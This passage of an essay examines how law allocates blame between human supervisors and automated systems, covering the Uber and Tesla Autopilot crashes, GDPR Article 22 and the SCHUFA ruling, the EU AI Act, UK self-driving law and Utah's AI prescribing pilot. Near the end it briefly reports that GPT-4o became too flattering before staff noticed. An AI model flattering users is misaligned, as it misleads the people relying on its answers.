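Elish's idea fits this case only partly. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear duty and, on the Board's findings, enough time, so she was not powerless. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within half an hour. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely looked at the recordings of what drivers were doing. A company could easily foresee that some driver would eventually stop watching. The criminal case dealt with the driver's lapse and not with the decisions that made a lapse so dangerous, although Uber reached a civil settlement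 with Herzberg's family.

#### Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo

A civil jury in Florida divided the blame for a similar crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

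McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled, 67%.

Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

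Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending, with no ruling reported by early December. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the court to reject what it sees as a duty to install safety features that are not industry standard. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Punitive damages would fall to about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

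McGee was more clearly at fault than many of the operators Elish discusses, but he still did not bear all the blame. The jury could ask whether Tesla should have expected drivers like him, a question that did not arise in Vasquez's prosecution. If the verdict survives, makers of such systems will have a strong financial reason to check whether drivers are paying attention and to limit where the systems work.

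### When a person's involvement decides which rights apply

Some legal rights depend on whether a human was involved in a decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

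The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. If a computer refuses a loan and a clerk presses a button to confirm it, the bank can claim that a human made the decision and that the applicant has no rights under Article 22. Guidance from European data protection authorities in 2018 rejected such token involvement and required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

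In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a debt. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could have refused to on the grounds that it had decided nothing.

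Under the ruling, what matters is how much the judgement of the person at the end of the process affects the decision, whatever their job title. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its loan officers are probably adding little. If it refuses 60, that is much less clear, and the court did not set a threshold. The ruling also makes it harder for businesses to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies.

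The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

The same Act made it easier to automate decisions. Companies no longer need one of the GDPR's narrow grounds to do so, unless sensitive data such as health records are involved, but they must tell people about a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. British law therefore relies less on a person being involved before a decision and more on one intervening afterwards, which helps only those who notice the decision and complain.

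Meaningful involvement may be difficult to prove. A reviewer who never overrules the system might be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the system might be right every time. Records of how long the reviewer spent, what else they read, and whether they reached their own view first would be better evidence than the number of decisions they changed.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent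 people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 then requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The two articles cover most of what a supervisor needs, but they set no minimum time per case and do not require anyone to measure how many errors a supervisor catches. A company could give its staff a clear display, a training course and a stop button, and still expect them to review a case every 20 seconds.

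These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not settle who pays when a supervisor misses a mistake. But if a system breaches it, a court could presume the system is defective under the new Product Liability Directive, so a developer whose system was practically impossible to supervise might have trouble blaming the supervisor.

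### The driver who no longer has to watch

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is responsible while a car drives itself. A car can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. The government must set a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, compare the approval process to a driving test for the vehicle.

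Every approved car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software company, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine this company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw the car's approval. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", and generally cannot be guilty of an offence that results from how the car drove itself. They remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and for taking over within a set time after the car signals them to. A licensed operator takes on the duties for cars that need no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis.

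This removes much of the risk that a passenger will be blamed for a machine's mistakes. If an approved car ran a red light while its user-in-charge was reading, the regulator would hold the company responsible. The user could be liable only if they ignored a proper request to take over, and even then a court might ask whether the warning gave them a fair chance to respond.

But the Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Both were in cars that needed constant human attention, and in Britain the person behind the wheel of such a car is still its driver. The Act leaves the ordinary rules in place for cars that do nearly all the driving but still need watching, whose drivers are the most likely to be blamed for a machine's mistakes. It does restrict marketing that could make people think an unapproved car drives itself. The full scheme is not yet in operation, and the government has been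 aiming for the second half of 2027.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah reduces human supervision on a schedule. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments through an app. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the AI system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription within about 15 minutes (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*).

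The system can choose only from low-risk treatments applied to the skin. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must block patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected, or pass them to a human. Physicians do less as the pilot goes on.

| Patients | What physicians do | What could happen to a bad prescription | Who would probably answer for it |
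|---|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription in advance | They should stop it before it reaches the pharmacy | The company, and either physician if the approval was careless |
| Up to 500 in the next stage | One reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week | The patient might use the treatment for several days first | The company for the prescription, and the physician for a careless review |
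| Everyone after that | They review at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | Possibly no physician ever sees it | Mainly the company |

The last column is a prediction, since no court has considered the arrangement. While physicians approve everything in advance, the usual rules on medical negligence fit well, because a professional has looked at the patient's details and made a choice. Once physicians only review cases afterwards, they can be careless in the review, but they have not chosen the treatment. Under monthly sampling, a person may never have made a decision about the individual patient, so a claim would have to concern the system's design, its testing or the size of the sample.

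Every prescription in Utah's pilots goes out under the licence of a human physician, who is the official prescriber even if they never saw it. That could make the physician a moral crumple zone. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla works against this by making the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and by barring it from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the system's output. Companies in the pilots must also carry insurance against claims over AI or show that they can pay them. It is less clear whether the state could discipline a physician over a prescription that nobody expected them to read.

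To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, and no serious adverse events. These conditions are better than a fixed date, but they are weaker than they look. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no such harm in 500 patients. Agreement is also a doubtful measure when physicians can see the system's recommendation, because automation bias would make them more likely to agree. TechTarget reports that in an earlier Utah pilot for repeat prescriptions, the reviewing clinicians mostly agreed when the system recommended a renewal. That could mean the system was good, the reviewers were lenient, or both. A stricter test would have physicians choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

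Monthly samples catch repeated faults better than rare ones. If the system writes 200 prescriptions a month and two are wrong, a random sample of 20 has only a 19% chance of including either. Over six such months, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 72%, but by then 12 patients have had the wrong treatment. Patients may report side effects sooner, and a severe one must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours and brings back full physician review. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs.

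Utah's Medical Licensing Board has raised concerns about how physicians supervise the pilot prescribing programs. The state's AI office replies that it has met with the board to work through the concerns and that it deliberately chose narrow, low-risk uses.

### Whether oversight rules protect companies

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial risk score experiment with Chen, made the best-known case against rules of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that the rules do harm in some cases, because they make a faulty system look safe enough to use and shift the blame for its errors from the agency and the vendor to front-line staff.

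Supply chains make this objection stronger. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while the firms using them know their own business but may never hear about the failures. A supervisor at one of those firms could be asked to catch errors that only the developer had reason to expect. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm using the model primarily responsible, including for preventing its staff from approving output without checking it, but would also give regulators power over developers and other suppliers. Microsoft, itself a supplier, helped fund their research, although this proposal hardly favours it.

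There is still a good case for oversight rules. Without a person who can change a decision, someone wrongly refused a loan may have nobody to appeal to. Staff in Allegheny County noticed when scores were wrong, and OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-4o had become too flattering, a change its tests had missed. A duty to supervise can also help claimants, because a company that ignored it will find it harder to argue that it was careful. Such rules do not have to shield anyone from liability. Tesla remained liable although McGee was supposed to be watching the road, and Utah requires human review while forbidding Nolla to exclude its own liability.

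Green's objection is most convincing where a law accepts the mere presence of a human as a safeguard. It is weaker against the SCHUFA ruling and Britain's test, which depend on whether the human makes a real difference. It is weaker still against the Automated Vehicles Act, which counts the person in the driving seat as a safeguard only after a request to take over. Green proposes that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

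Airports already run a similar test, in which software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and managers record how many the screeners find. A bank could mix 50 loan decisions it knows to be wrong into a month's real ones. If its reviewers corrected only ten, the bank would know they were missing about 80% of such mistakes. Few companies will volunteer, since the results could be used against them in court, so legislators would probably have to require the test and set a passing score.
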